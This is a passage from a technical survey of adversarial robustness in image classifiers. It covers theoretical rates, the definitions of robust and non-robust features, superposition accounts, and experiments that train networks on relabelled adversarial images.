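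The exponent β(1+α)/(β+1) comes from narrow regions where the more likely label changes. A classifier that ignores such a region of width h loses accuracy of order h^(β+1), while one that follows it creates boundaries that expose inputs within ε of them to attack. Ignoring the region loses less accuracy under attack when h is smaller than about ε^(1/(β+1)), so it is then better to use a simpler decision boundary than the Bayes classifier's.

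If η(x) is smoother along some coordinates than others, the attack term depends only on the least smooth coordinate, while the statistical term depends on the harmonic mean of all the coordinates' smoothness values. Greater smoothness in one direction can therefore make learning faster without reducing the attack term.

Morris and colleagues bound the distance between the adversarial and ordinary Bayes boundaries by a term of order √ε, or of order ε for smooth boundaries. These bounds replaced an earlier one of order ε^(1/(d+2)). For a 28 by 28 image (d = 784) and ε = 0.01, the earlier expression is 0.994, compared with 0.1 for √ε, ignoring constants. Morris and colleagues also give heuristic calculations which suggest that the new rates are the best possible.

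The example with standard deviations 2 and 1 has a smooth boundary in this sense, and for small ε the boundary moves by about 1.67ε. This is also an existence result. At ε = 0.5, the two classifiers are still far enough apart for one to be non-robust and the other robustly useful.

### How many examples does a learner need?

The rates in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* also show when a learner can't achieve the best ordinary and adversarial rates together. For d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and a radius of n^(−1/2), the best adversarial excess risk is of order n^(−3/8). If the learner must also achieve the best ordinary rate for the whole class of distributions, this rises to n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, the increase is a factor of n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 for a million examples.

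The number of coordinates matters much more. With the same α and β but d = 784, as in a 28 by 28 image, the statistical term is n^(−0.0019). Halving it would take about 2^524 times as much data. Ordinary learning has the same problem, which comes from how little the theory assumes about the distribution.

The paper's method classified 569 breast tumours using three measurements. It set how much to smooth its estimate of η(x) by testing different amounts under attack. Its mean test error over perturbation radii from 0 to 0.08 was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for an adversarially trained neural network.

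Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can require far more examples than standard learning. In their model, the two classes are normally distributed in d dimensions with means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). If the constant of proportionality is small enough, one example is sufficient for high standard accuracy. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, however, any algorithm with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples does little better, on average over θ, than guessing. A simple averaging method needs about ε²√d examples, for radii in a suitable range.

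The critical radius of a linear feature shows where the gap comes from. Let d = 10,000, let every entry of θ be 1, and let the noise have standard deviation 5. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average of the results as the weight vector. Typical results are:

| Training examples | Standard accuracy | ℓ∞ critical radius | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
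| 1 | 99.996% | 0.25 | below 0.01% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 0.66 | 99.6% |
| unlimited | above 99.99% | 1 | above 99.99% |

With one example, the learned weights are mostly noise. The noise largely cancels in the score on a new input, so standard accuracy is already high. However, the ℓ∞ attacker can use every weight, including the noisy ones, to change the score. More examples reduce the noise and therefore how much the attacker can change the score. A robustly useful feature exists regardless of the number of examples, but finding it requires the extra ones.

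The gap depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also found that when coordinates take only two values, rounding each coordinate to the nearer value before using a linear classifier removes the need for extra data.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, ask whether a learner can come close to the lowest corrupted-instance risk in a fixed class of classifiers, without assuming a particular distribution. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If it is finite, ordinary learning needs only a finite number of examples for any desired accuracy, and they proved that the same is true under attack, for any perturbation set.

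However, the learner may have to return a classifier outside the original class, such as a majority vote among several classifiers in the class. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 for which no learner can succeed if it must return a member of the class. Their general upper bound on the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the VC dimension, and it doesn't guarantee that a computer can find the classifier quickly.

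Their theorem limits how much worse the learned classifier can be than the best classifier in the class, so it gives a robustly useful feature only if the class contains a classifier with robust accuracy clearly above 1/2. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Gourdeau and colleagues, which concerns the error-region risk.

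## Do the definitions capture what is meant by a non-robust feature?

People usually use "non-robust feature" to mean a faint pattern in the data that predicts the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. The formal definition also admits features that contain no such pattern. Goh showed this by building useful non-robust features from linear ones, both by pooling and by mixing.

### Pooling weak features and mixing in noise

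Goh builds a pooled feature by taking all the linear features whose robustness is below a threshold, flipping signs so that each is positively correlated with the label, and adding them up. For example, suppose the data vary along 400 perpendicular directions with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, and the features along these directions, scaled to variance 1, are uncorrelated and each have usefulness 0.03. An ℓ2 attacker with radius 0.2 can change any one of these features by up to 0.2/0.1 = 2. Their sum, also scaled to variance 1, has usefulness 0.03 × √400 = 0.6. The attacker can change this sum by up to 2 as well, so its robust usefulness is 0.6 − 2 = −1.4. The average of the weak coordinates in the data of Tsipras and colleagues is another pooled feature.

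A mixed feature combines a robustly useful feature with a non-robust useless one. Let x₁ = y, and let x₂ be noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, independent of the label. The labels are balanced and the ℓ2 radius is again 0.2. The feature x₁ + cx₂, scaled to variance 1, has these values:

| c | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.717 |
| 5 | 0.999 | −0.020 |
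| 10 | 0.995 | −1.005 |
| 100 | 0.707 | −13.4 |

For c = 10, the variance before scaling is 1 + 100 × 0.0001 = 1.01, so usefulness is 1/√1.01 = 0.995. A perturbation of size 1 can change the scaled feature by √101/√1.01 = 10, so a perturbation of size 0.2 can reduce usefulness to 0.995 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.005.

The mixed feature predicts the label only through x₁, which is robust. The attacker changes the feature mainly through x₂, which does not predict the label. Goh calls this cross contamination and considers it a flaw in the definition of robust usefulness.

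The best attack on the pooled feature moves the input by 0.01 along each of the 400 directions. This is a tenth of a standard deviation, so each value still looks ordinary. The best attack on x₁ + 10x₂ moves x₂ by about 0.2, or 20 standard deviations, to a value that no ordinary input from either class has. The definition does not capture this difference because it depends only on how far the feature's value can fall.

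### The same representation, split differently

Two useful non-robust features can add up to a robustly useful one. For example, x₁ − 10x₂ has the same usefulness and robust usefulness as x₁ + 10x₂, but their sum is proportional to x₁, which has usefulness 1 and robust usefulness 0.8.

Suppose one network's penultimate layer computes x₁ and x₂, and another's computes x₁ + 10x₂ and x₁ − 10x₂. A linear classifier on either layer can produce the same scores. If both networks predict sgn(x₁), both classify every attacked input correctly, but every feature in the second network is useful and non-robust. The attacker can't exploit this because any change to x₂ that lowers one feature raises the other by the same amount. The number of non-robust features in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable the network is.

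The split does matter if a network has only one of the two features. The classifier sgn(x₁ + 10x₂) correctly classifies almost every ordinary input but misclassifies almost every attacked one. No other function of x₁ + 10x₂ is robustly useful either, because a perturbation of size 0.199 can give each class the other's distribution of values. The definition correctly identifies a weakness in this network, even though the data contain no fragile predictive pattern.

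An obvious repair is to exclude any feature that is the sum of a robustly useful part and a useless part. But this would exclude pooled features too. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, the scaled average m of the weak coordinates has usefulness 0.949, and x₁ has 0.90. Let

h = m − 1.054x₁.

The usefulness of h is 0.949 − 1.054 × 0.90 = 0, so m = 1.054x₁ + h is also the sum of a robustly useful feature and a useless one. If the data have a robustly useful feature, the same subtraction splits any useful non-robust feature in this way.

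A repair would need a stricter meaning of "useless". The noise x₂ is independent of both the label and x₁, so it can't improve a prediction in any combination. The feature h has zero usefulness alone, but combining it with x₁ recovers m, which predicts the label much better than x₁ does. In 2019 Goh considered it an open problem to find a succinct definition that separates the two cases.

### The reply from Ilyas and colleagues

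Ilyas and colleagues accepted the criticism. They note in their paper that the framework doesn't necessarily match the intuitive notion of a non-robust feature, and in their reply to Goh they call a more comprehensive definition an important direction for future work. But they argue that their experiments, in which networks learn from adversarially perturbed images with new labels, rule out mixed features as the explanation.

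The two-coordinate example shows why. Suppose an attacker perturbs every input to reverse the sign of x₁ + 10x₂, and someone then relabels each input with the opposite class. An input that started with y = +1 now has x₁ = 0.98, x₂ close to −0.2 and the new label −1. Training on the correlation loss gives a score proportional to −0.98x₁ + 0.2x₂. On ordinary inputs x₂ is close to zero and x₁ equals the true label, so this classifier is always wrong. A learner that used only x₂ would do no better than guessing.

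With a pooled feature, the perturbation adds weak but real evidence for the new label, and a learner can use the same evidence on ordinary inputs. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on relabelled photographs generalised to ordinary test images, so the perturbations in those photographs can't have consisted only of noise like x₂. This supports the existence of non-robust features in the intended sense, but it doesn't show that every useful non-robust feature in a network is of this kind.

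### Stability without labels

The label-free definition of Garg and colleagues does not depend on what a feature predicts. A function is (ε, δ, γ) robust if the probability that an attacker with radius ε can change its value by δ or more is at most γ (γ here is a probability, not robust usefulness).

This definition still depends on the split if someone applies it to a network's features one at a time, since x₁ is stable and x₁ + 10x₂ isn't. But Garg and colleagues also show how to construct features from the data and the attacker's distance measure, without any network.

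The method joins every pair of data points that are at most a distance T apart in a graph. It then gives each point a value, minimising the sum of squared differences between joined points while keeping the mean of the values at 0 and the sum of their squares at 1. The solution is the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which points are joined.

For the data with x₁ = y and x₂ as noise, let T = 1.2. Points in the same class are almost certainly within 0.1 of each other, and points in different classes are at least 2 apart, so the graph has two separate groups and the eigenvector gives one value to each class. An attacker who moves every point by up to 0.2 changes each distance by at most 0.4, which is too little to join the groups or split them. The method therefore recovers x₁, up to scale and sign, without using labels.

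In general, Garg and colleagues prove that moving every point by up to ε changes the list of feature values, apart from a possible flip of all signs, by a distance of at most

2√2 × √((λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻)/(λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻)).

Here λ₂ and λ₃ are the second and third smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian, and the superscripts + and − denote the graphs with thresholds T + 2ε and T − 2ε. The bound is small if changing the threshold hardly affects λ₂ and λ₂ is well below λ₃. In the example, λ₂⁺ and λ₂⁻ are both 0, so the bound is 0.

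However, a feature constructed this way may not predict the label. Suppose a third coordinate is +1 or −1 independently of y. The data now form four groups, and any assignment that is constant within each group incurs no penalty. The second eigenvector could therefore depend only on the third coordinate and not on the class. The first three non-constant eigenvectors together recover both coordinates, but finding the useful combination still requires labels.

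Garg and colleagues also prove a limit on all features, useful or not. If any function on the dataset keeps its values within δ under perturbations of size ε, then the spectral feature with T = 2ε/3 keeps its values within

δ × √(8(d + 1)/(λ₃ − λ₂))

under perturbations of size ε/6. In this formula d is the largest number of neighbours any point has within distance ε, and the eigenvalues come from the graph with threshold ε/3. A very unstable spectral feature is therefore evidence that every feature with enough variation is unstable, including every classifier.

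Garg and colleagues describe this limit as mainly of theoretical interest, because a graph with enough structure at such short distances would often require an extremely large dataset. They also compared their upper bound with the errors of adversarially trained networks on all 45 pairs of handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.52 after removing one outlier.

### Features from a kernel

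Tsilivis and Kempe obtain a split from the network's training dynamics. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the network's output at x. To calculate it, one multiplies the output's slope with respect to each weight at x by the slope at x′, then adds up the products over all weights.

For an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights and very small training steps, the kernel stays constant during training. Training on squared error then ends, on average over the starting weights, with the prediction

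f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y,

where X is the list of training inputs, Y is the list of their labels, and Θ(X, X) is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. If this matrix has eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, the prediction is the sum of the features

fᵢ(x) = (vᵢ·Y) Θ(x, X)vᵢ / λᵢ.

Tsilivis and Kempe thus have a rule for dividing the prediction into features. For a linear model, the kernel is x·x′, and the features follow the directions in which the data vary most. In the two-coordinate example with plenty of data, this gives x₁ and a near-zero multiple of x₂, rather than x₁ + 10x₂ and x₁ − 10x₂.

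The rule still depends on the choice of units and architecture. If someone recorded x₂ in units a hundred times smaller, both coordinates would have variance 1 and their eigenvalues would be equal. The method could then equally return x₁ + 100x₂ and x₁ − 100x₂ (in the original units), both of which are non-robust at radius 0.2. The architecture affects the kernel, although Tsilivis and Kempe found fairly similar leading features across the architectures they tried.

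They applied the method to handwritten digits and to cars and planes from CIFAR-10, using the fast gradient sign method to attack each feature separately. Features with large eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were recognisable. One seemed to represent the dominant colour of an image, and another its horizontal edges. They also found many useful non-robust features, which looked random to people. By contrast, Goh found no clear examples of these in the corresponding decomposition for a linear model.

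Wide networks fit the features with large eigenvalues first, so they tend to learn robust features early in training and non-robust ones later. Tsilivis and Kempe observed this pattern for kernel features but did not prove it, and Singh and colleagues report a proof.

Tsilivis and Kempe then tried to build classifiers from the robust kernel features alone, but generally couldn't achieve non-trivial performance without losing robustness. This doesn't contradict the rule that non-negative sums of robustly useful features are robustly useful, because their accuracy-based definition can count a feature as robust even if its robust usefulness is negative.

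The constant kernel is also an idealisation. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the kernel of a convolutional network of practical size changed during training. Under adversarial training, it changed faster at first and settled earlier than under standard training, with more weight on its leading features. A list of features from the initial kernel may therefore not describe the trained network.

### Scoring the whole representation

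Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, score a representation as a whole. Their representation T is a random function of the input, such as a network's activations with noise added. One version of their method chooses T to minimise

mmse(Y | T) + βΦ(T | X).

The first term is the smallest mean squared error with which anyone could predict the label from T. The second measures how much the distribution of T changes when the input changes slightly, and β ≥ 0 sets its weight. Formally, Φ is the Fisher information,

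Φ(T | X) = E[‖∇ₓ log p(T | X)‖²],

the average squared slope of the log-probability of T as the input changes. Another version replaces the squared error with mutual information, which measures how much T reveals about the label.

Pensia and colleagues prove that applying any smooth reversible function to T leaves the score unchanged. Replacing (T₁, T₂) with (T₁ + 10T₂, T₁ − 10T₂) therefore doesn't affect the score, which removes the problem of the split, but only if the noise is in T before the transformation. If T = Ax + noise, where A is a matrix and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, then Φ is the sum of the squared entries of A. Adding such noise to x₁ and x₂ gives Φ = 2, but adding fresh noise to x₁ + 10x₂ and x₁ − 10x₂ gives Φ = 202. Choosing where to add the noise is thus another way of choosing a scale for the features.

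The method also handles Goh's mixed feature correctly. Suppose T = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise. Any weight on x₂ makes T less informative about the label and raises Φ, which equals w₁² + w₂², so the best choice has w₂ = 0.

The drawback is that the method no longer classifies individual features, so it can't identify a particular feature as useful but non-robust at a given radius. It also can't score an ordinary deterministic feature that varies smoothly with the input, because Φ is finite only if there is noise.

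The robustness guarantees are also weaker than a worst-case bound. The Fisher information is an average over inputs and describes only very small ℓ2 perturbations. Pensia and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that the prediction stays the same throughout a ball of radius ε, but the bound includes an error term that they control only as ε approaches zero.

One of their lemmas also needs a correction. According to the lemma, moving x by ε in any direction changes the distribution of T by ε²Φ/2 plus smaller terms, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, with Φ taken at x. But if T = x₁ + noise, then Φ = 1, and moving x₂ doesn't change T at all. The lemma should therefore give the expression as an upper bound, which is enough for their robustness argument.

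### Robust and non-robust features of the same pattern

The intuitive picture that robust and non-robust features respond to separate things in an image may also be wrong. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish a feature from a pattern, which is a set of images, such as all those containing a stop sign. A non-robust feature might respond to an accidental regularity in the dataset that is unrelated to any robust feature. Or it might respond to a small part of something people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, in which case Springer et al. call it entangled with robust features.

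To look for entanglement, they trained classifiers on relabelled images in which mainly non-robust features should predict the label, and tested them on images designed to contain only robust features. They made each test image by starting from an unrelated image and adjusting its pixels until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same penultimate-layer activations as on the original image.

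If the non-robust features were unrelated to the robust ones, accuracy should have been at chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, accuracy was 21% to 23% on test images made with adversarially trained networks. It fell to 11% to 14% with a stricter training set, in which robust features pointed to the wrong class. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, accuracy with the stricter training set was still 22% to 24%.

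Springer and colleagues conclude that standard networks learn entangled non-robust features. The evidence is clearer on the ImageNet images than on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the stricter control was close to chance. The conclusion also depends on the test images containing only robust features. An adversarially trained network isn't perfectly robust, so some of the activations they matched may have been non-robust.

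Entanglement doesn't require a new definition, because usefulness and robust usefulness describe one function at a time and don't specify whether two functions respond to the same part of an image. A mixed feature such as x₁ + 10x₂ is entangled with x₁, although noise of this kind couldn't explain accuracy above chance after training on relabelled data.

### Superposition

Recent accounts try to explain non-robust features by the way networks store information. In these accounts, a "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activations. If the network represents more properties than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition, these directions can't all be perpendicular. Superposition works well on ordinary inputs if most of the properties are absent from any one input.

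Suppose the activations are Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the strength of property i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. Measuring property j along its own direction gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is interference from the other properties. If vⱼ has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other directions, an attacker who can change every property by 0.05 can move this measurement by 0.05 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.55. If the directions were perpendicular, the attacker could move it by only 0.05. This is the dual-norm calculation for an ℓ∞ attack, with the overlaps as weights.

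Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this mechanism in small models that compress 100 properties into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the properties rarer increased superposition, and the models generally became more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. But models with the same overall amount of superposition could differ in robustness, so the arrangement of the directions matters too.

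Gorton and Lewis could not directly measure or change superposition in ResNet-18. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate activations using a few directions at a time, and found that the activations of more robust networks were easier to reconstruct. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but activations could be easier to reconstruct for other reasons. The experiment also tests only the effect of robustness on superposition, not the reverse.

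Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task with a known rule. Each input contains several amounts of evidence for each class, and the true label is the class with the largest total. A linear network has to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. For this network they prove that the ℓ2 perturbation that most increases the score of class k relative to class j is proportional to

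Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_k and w_j are the weights that the network uses to score the two classes. Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely followed this direction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when there were as many dimensions as classes. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the prediction without changing the true label. Robust usefulness would also penalise perturbations that change the true label.

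They also prove that two linear networks have the same best attacks if the directions in one are a rotation or reflection of those in the other. In their experiments, attacks transferred between separately trained networks 5% of the time when the input properties were uncorrelated and 98% of the time when strong correlations forced the networks into similar arrangements. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the non-robust features that different networks learn from the same data. The two explanations are compatible, since the arrangement of directions also depends on the data.

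The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network, and compared how each attack changed the class scores with the changes expected from interference. They left out the original and target classes, whose scores an attack changes by design. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The networks with two-dimensional layers were only 59% accurate on ordinary images. Interference in the final layer explains the form of attacks well in severely compressed networks, but much less well in wider ones.

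These accounts explain how non-robust features can arise inside networks, but they don't replace the definitions. A network's measurement of a property is a function of the input, so one can calculate its usefulness and robust usefulness as for any other feature. A property can be robust in one network and non-robust in another if the second stores it in a direction that overlaps with many others.

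The feature x₁ + 10x₂ is a simple case of such interference. It stores two quantities in one dimension, and x₂ is usually tiny, so it interferes only when an attacker makes it large. Superposition can therefore produce the mixed features that Goh described. But interference from pure noise can't explain why networks learn anything useful from relabelled images.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that the interfering features are themselves useful, so a perturbation contains real evidence for the new label. If so, superposition and predictive patterns in the data both contribute to the same attacks. They did not test this explanation or their broader suggestion that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues make the narrower claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Their two proofs cover only the linear model, and the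 evidence for deep networks is experimental.

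## Do real datasets contain useful non-robust features?

Under the formal definitions, a classifier that is usually right on ordinary inputs and usually wrong under attack is itself a useful non-robust feature. One example is the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on handwritten 3s and 7s, which had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary inputs and 99% under attack. If the two digits are equally common, its output has usefulness 1 − 2 × 0.016 = 0.97 and robust usefulness 1 − 2 × 0.99 = −0.98.

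A classifier's failure under attack doesn't show that the images contain fragile patterns that predict the label. The classifier sgn(x₁ + 10x₂), based on Goh's mixed feature, fails in the same way, although the attacker only has to manipulate noise. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether fragile patterns in real images predict the label by themselves. They couldn't check features one by one, because any function of an image counts as a feature.

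*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* builds training sets on which, as far as possible, only robust or only non-robust features are useful. It then trains new networks on these sets in the standard way and tests them on the original test images. If a network does better than guessing on those images, it must have learned something that is useful on the original distribution.

Test accuracy is only a proxy for usefulness in these experiments. The image datasets have nine or ten classes rather than two, and the accuracy of a whole network doesn't measure the usefulness of any single feature.

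### Keeping only the features of a robust network

The robustified set is meant to keep the features that an adversarially trained network C uses and make all others useless. Let F_C be the list of activations in C's penultimate layer. The new distribution D_R should satisfy

E_{D_R}[y f(x)] = E_D[y f(x)] for every f in F_C, and 0 for every other feature.

No distribution can satisfy this literally if F_C contains a useful feature. Suppose f is a useful feature in F_C, and neither h nor f + h is in F_C. The condition requires both E[y h] and E[y(f + h)] to be 0, but their difference is E[y f], which isn't 0. The condition therefore describes an aim, which Ilyas and colleagues approximated on CIFAR-10 as follows:

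1. Train C adversarially against an ℓ2 attacker of radius 0.5.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
3. Adjust the pixels of the random image over 1,000 steps until C's penultimate activations are close to those for x.
4. Add the adjusted image to the new training set with the label y.

Because the starting image is random, anything that remains of it is unrelated to y. The method assumes that step 3 doesn't change features outside F_C.

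As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of C. The resulting images mostly resemble the random starting images, so their labels look wrong to a person. The table gives the accuracy of each new network on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training method and data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
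|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, non-robust control | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified set produced a much more robust classifier than standard training on the original images, so the data affect robustness even with the same training method. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network's architecture differed from C's, which suggests that the images don't merely encode C's weights.

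However, the new network was still much less robust than C. At radius 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77% on the robustified images it had trained on, 62% on robustified versions of test images, and 48% on ordinary test images. The drop from 77% to 62% comes from imperfect generalisation, and the further drop to 48% comes from the difference between robustified and ordinary images.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

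The other construction starts from a standard network. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class t and used projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that makes the network predict t. They then labelled the perturbed image t. Nearly all of these images look to a person like ordinary photographs with the wrong label.

In the random set, t is equally likely to be any class. In the fixed set, t is always the class after the true one on the list of classes, so all images of one class get the same wrong label. The two sets aim at different conditions on E[y f(x)], where y is now the new label:

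| Feature on the original data | Aim for the random set | Aim for the fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Useful, non-robust | positive | positive |
| Robustly useful | about 0 | negative |
| Not useful | about 0 | any value |

Features that aren't useful on the original data can't help classify the original test images, so they can have any value in the fixed set.

With two classes, the definition guarantees the negative value in the fixed set. In that set t = −y, where y is the original label. If f is γ-robustly useful, the average of y f(x + δ) is at least γ for any allowed perturbations, so the average of t f(x + δ) is at most −γ. The definition does not guarantee the positive values for non-robust features. It only implies that some perturbation reverses each of these features, and the attack on the network may use a different one.

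Standard training on the relabelled images gave the following accuracy on the original test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 ImageNet categories into nine classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. Since 118 of the categories are dogs, always answering "dog" would score 58% if every category had the same number of test images. But the fixed set labels every dog as something else, so a network couldn't learn from it to always answer "dog".

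Ilyas and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images. Networks trained on the random set reached 55% accuracy and those trained on the fixed set reached 44%, so their accuracy didn't come only from quirks of the original test images.

The results also bear on why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed dataset made with a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. The architectures that learned more from this dataset were also more vulnerable, after ordinary training, to attacks computed on the ResNet-50. We would expect this if attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features, though five architectures are a small sample.

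### Why a fixed wrong label is the stronger test

The perturbation that pushes an image towards class t may also slightly strengthen robust features of t. A network trained on the random set could learn from this slight change, because the robust features of the original image are unrelated to the new label and so don't counteract it.

The artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues show how large the effect can be. The coordinate x₁ matches the label 95% of the time, and each of the 10,000 weak coordinates has mean 0.03y. Suppose the attacked classifier gives every coordinate a positive weight. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.06 towards label t then adds 0.06t to every coordinate. If the new classifier trains on the correlation loss, its weight on each coordinate is proportional to the average product of that coordinate and the new label:

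| Training set | Weight on x₁ | Weight on each weak coordinate | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy if x₁ were the only coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.03 | 99.9% | 95% |
| Random labels | 0.06 | 0.06 | 99.9% | 95% |
| Fixed wrong labels | −0.84 | 0.03 | 99.7% | 5% |

The last column describes data with no non-robust feature. A learner trained on the random set would still reach 95%, because a leak of 0.06 is enough to give x₁ a weight with the right sign. On the fixed set, the leak is far too small to offset the wrong labels, and accuracy falls to 5%. High accuracy after training on the fixed set is therefore much better evidence of non-robust features than high accuracy after training on the random set.

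Real networks behaved similarly when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, whose features are mostly robust. Training on the random set gave 25.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while training on the fixed set gave only 5.8%, which is worse than guessing. The network trained on the fixed set had mostly learned the wrong labels from robust features. When they relabelled the test images by the same fixed rule, its predictions matched 65.5% of the new labels, compared with only 16.2% for a network trained on the fixed set made with a standard network.

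Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the leak in the random set and found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this but describe the effect as small. The fixed set answers the objection about leakage more directly.

The example also shows why a classifier can learn from perturbations. In the random set, the content of the original image is unrelated to the new label, so it averages out and leaves only the perturbation. Under an ℓ2 attack on a linear classifier with weights w, the perturbation towards t is tεw/‖w‖₂. With enough data, training on the correlation loss therefore gives weights in the same direction as w, however small ε is. The new classifier then uses the same features as the old one, including the robust ones.

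In the fixed set, the perturbation and the original content indicate opposite labels, and the result of training can depend on the loss. Suppose x₁ equals y plus noise with standard deviation 0.5, and x₂ equals 0.1y plus noise with standard deviation 0.01. A classifier trained on squared error relies almost entirely on x₂ because it is more reliable. An ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5 therefore moves x₂ by almost 0.5 and barely changes x₁. After relabelling, x₁ is centred near −t and x₂ near 0.4t.

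Training on the correlation loss now gives more weight to x₁, because its values are larger, and the resulting classifier is right on only 3% of ordinary inputs. Training on squared error gives far more weight to x₂, because its noise is very small, and the classifier is almost always right. A learner can therefore rely more on a fragile pattern than a robust one when the fragile pattern predicts the new labels more reliably. Deep networks also learn their features, so this linear calculation suggests a mechanism but doesn't prove that the same thing happens in deep networks.

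### Perturbations that teach a network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and can't be used to train a new network to classify ordinary images. The attack pushes one network towards the target class while keeping a group of separately trained networks on the original class, so it tends to exploit weaknesses specific to the attacked network.

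*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, published in January 2026, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary perturbations gave 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed wrong labels. Training on Nakkiran's perturbations gave 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively, which is near or below chance.

Ilyas and colleagues think Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, since models trained on the perturbations that failed to transfer didn't generalize to the original test set. Useful non-robust features can exist alongside such bugs, but because the bugs exist, a successful attack alone isn't evidence of such a feature.

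The January 2026 paper proposes a way to tell the two apart. It trains four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averages their outputs. It then measures how much an attack changes this average:

distance between the average outputs for the original and attacked image / typical distance between the average outputs for ordinary images of the two classes.

The Jensen-Shannon distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A ratio near 1 means that the attack affects the other copies about as much as replacing the image with an ordinary image of the target class would. A ratio near 0 means that the other copies are hardly affected, so the paper classifies the attack as a bug of one network.

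A test with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes supports this distinction. The attacked network had been trained with these changes, so it should have learned features that survive them. After the random changes, the network still assigned the target label to 95.1% of the ordinary attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, but to only 3.9% of the non-transferable attacks. It assigned 85.7% of the non-transferable attacks the label of the original image again.

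The share of bugs depends strongly on the radius. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that have a ratio below 0.05. It compares standard training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when the weights change slightly.

| ℓ∞ radius | Robust accuracy, standard | Likely bugs, standard | Robust accuracy, sharpness-aware | Likely bugs, sharpness-aware |
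|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 79.1% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Weak attacks on the standard network often exploited bugs, while strong ones nearly always changed features that the other copies also used. Sharpness-aware minimisation removed most of the bugs but didn't make the shared features more robust. The average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change them was 0.013 with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

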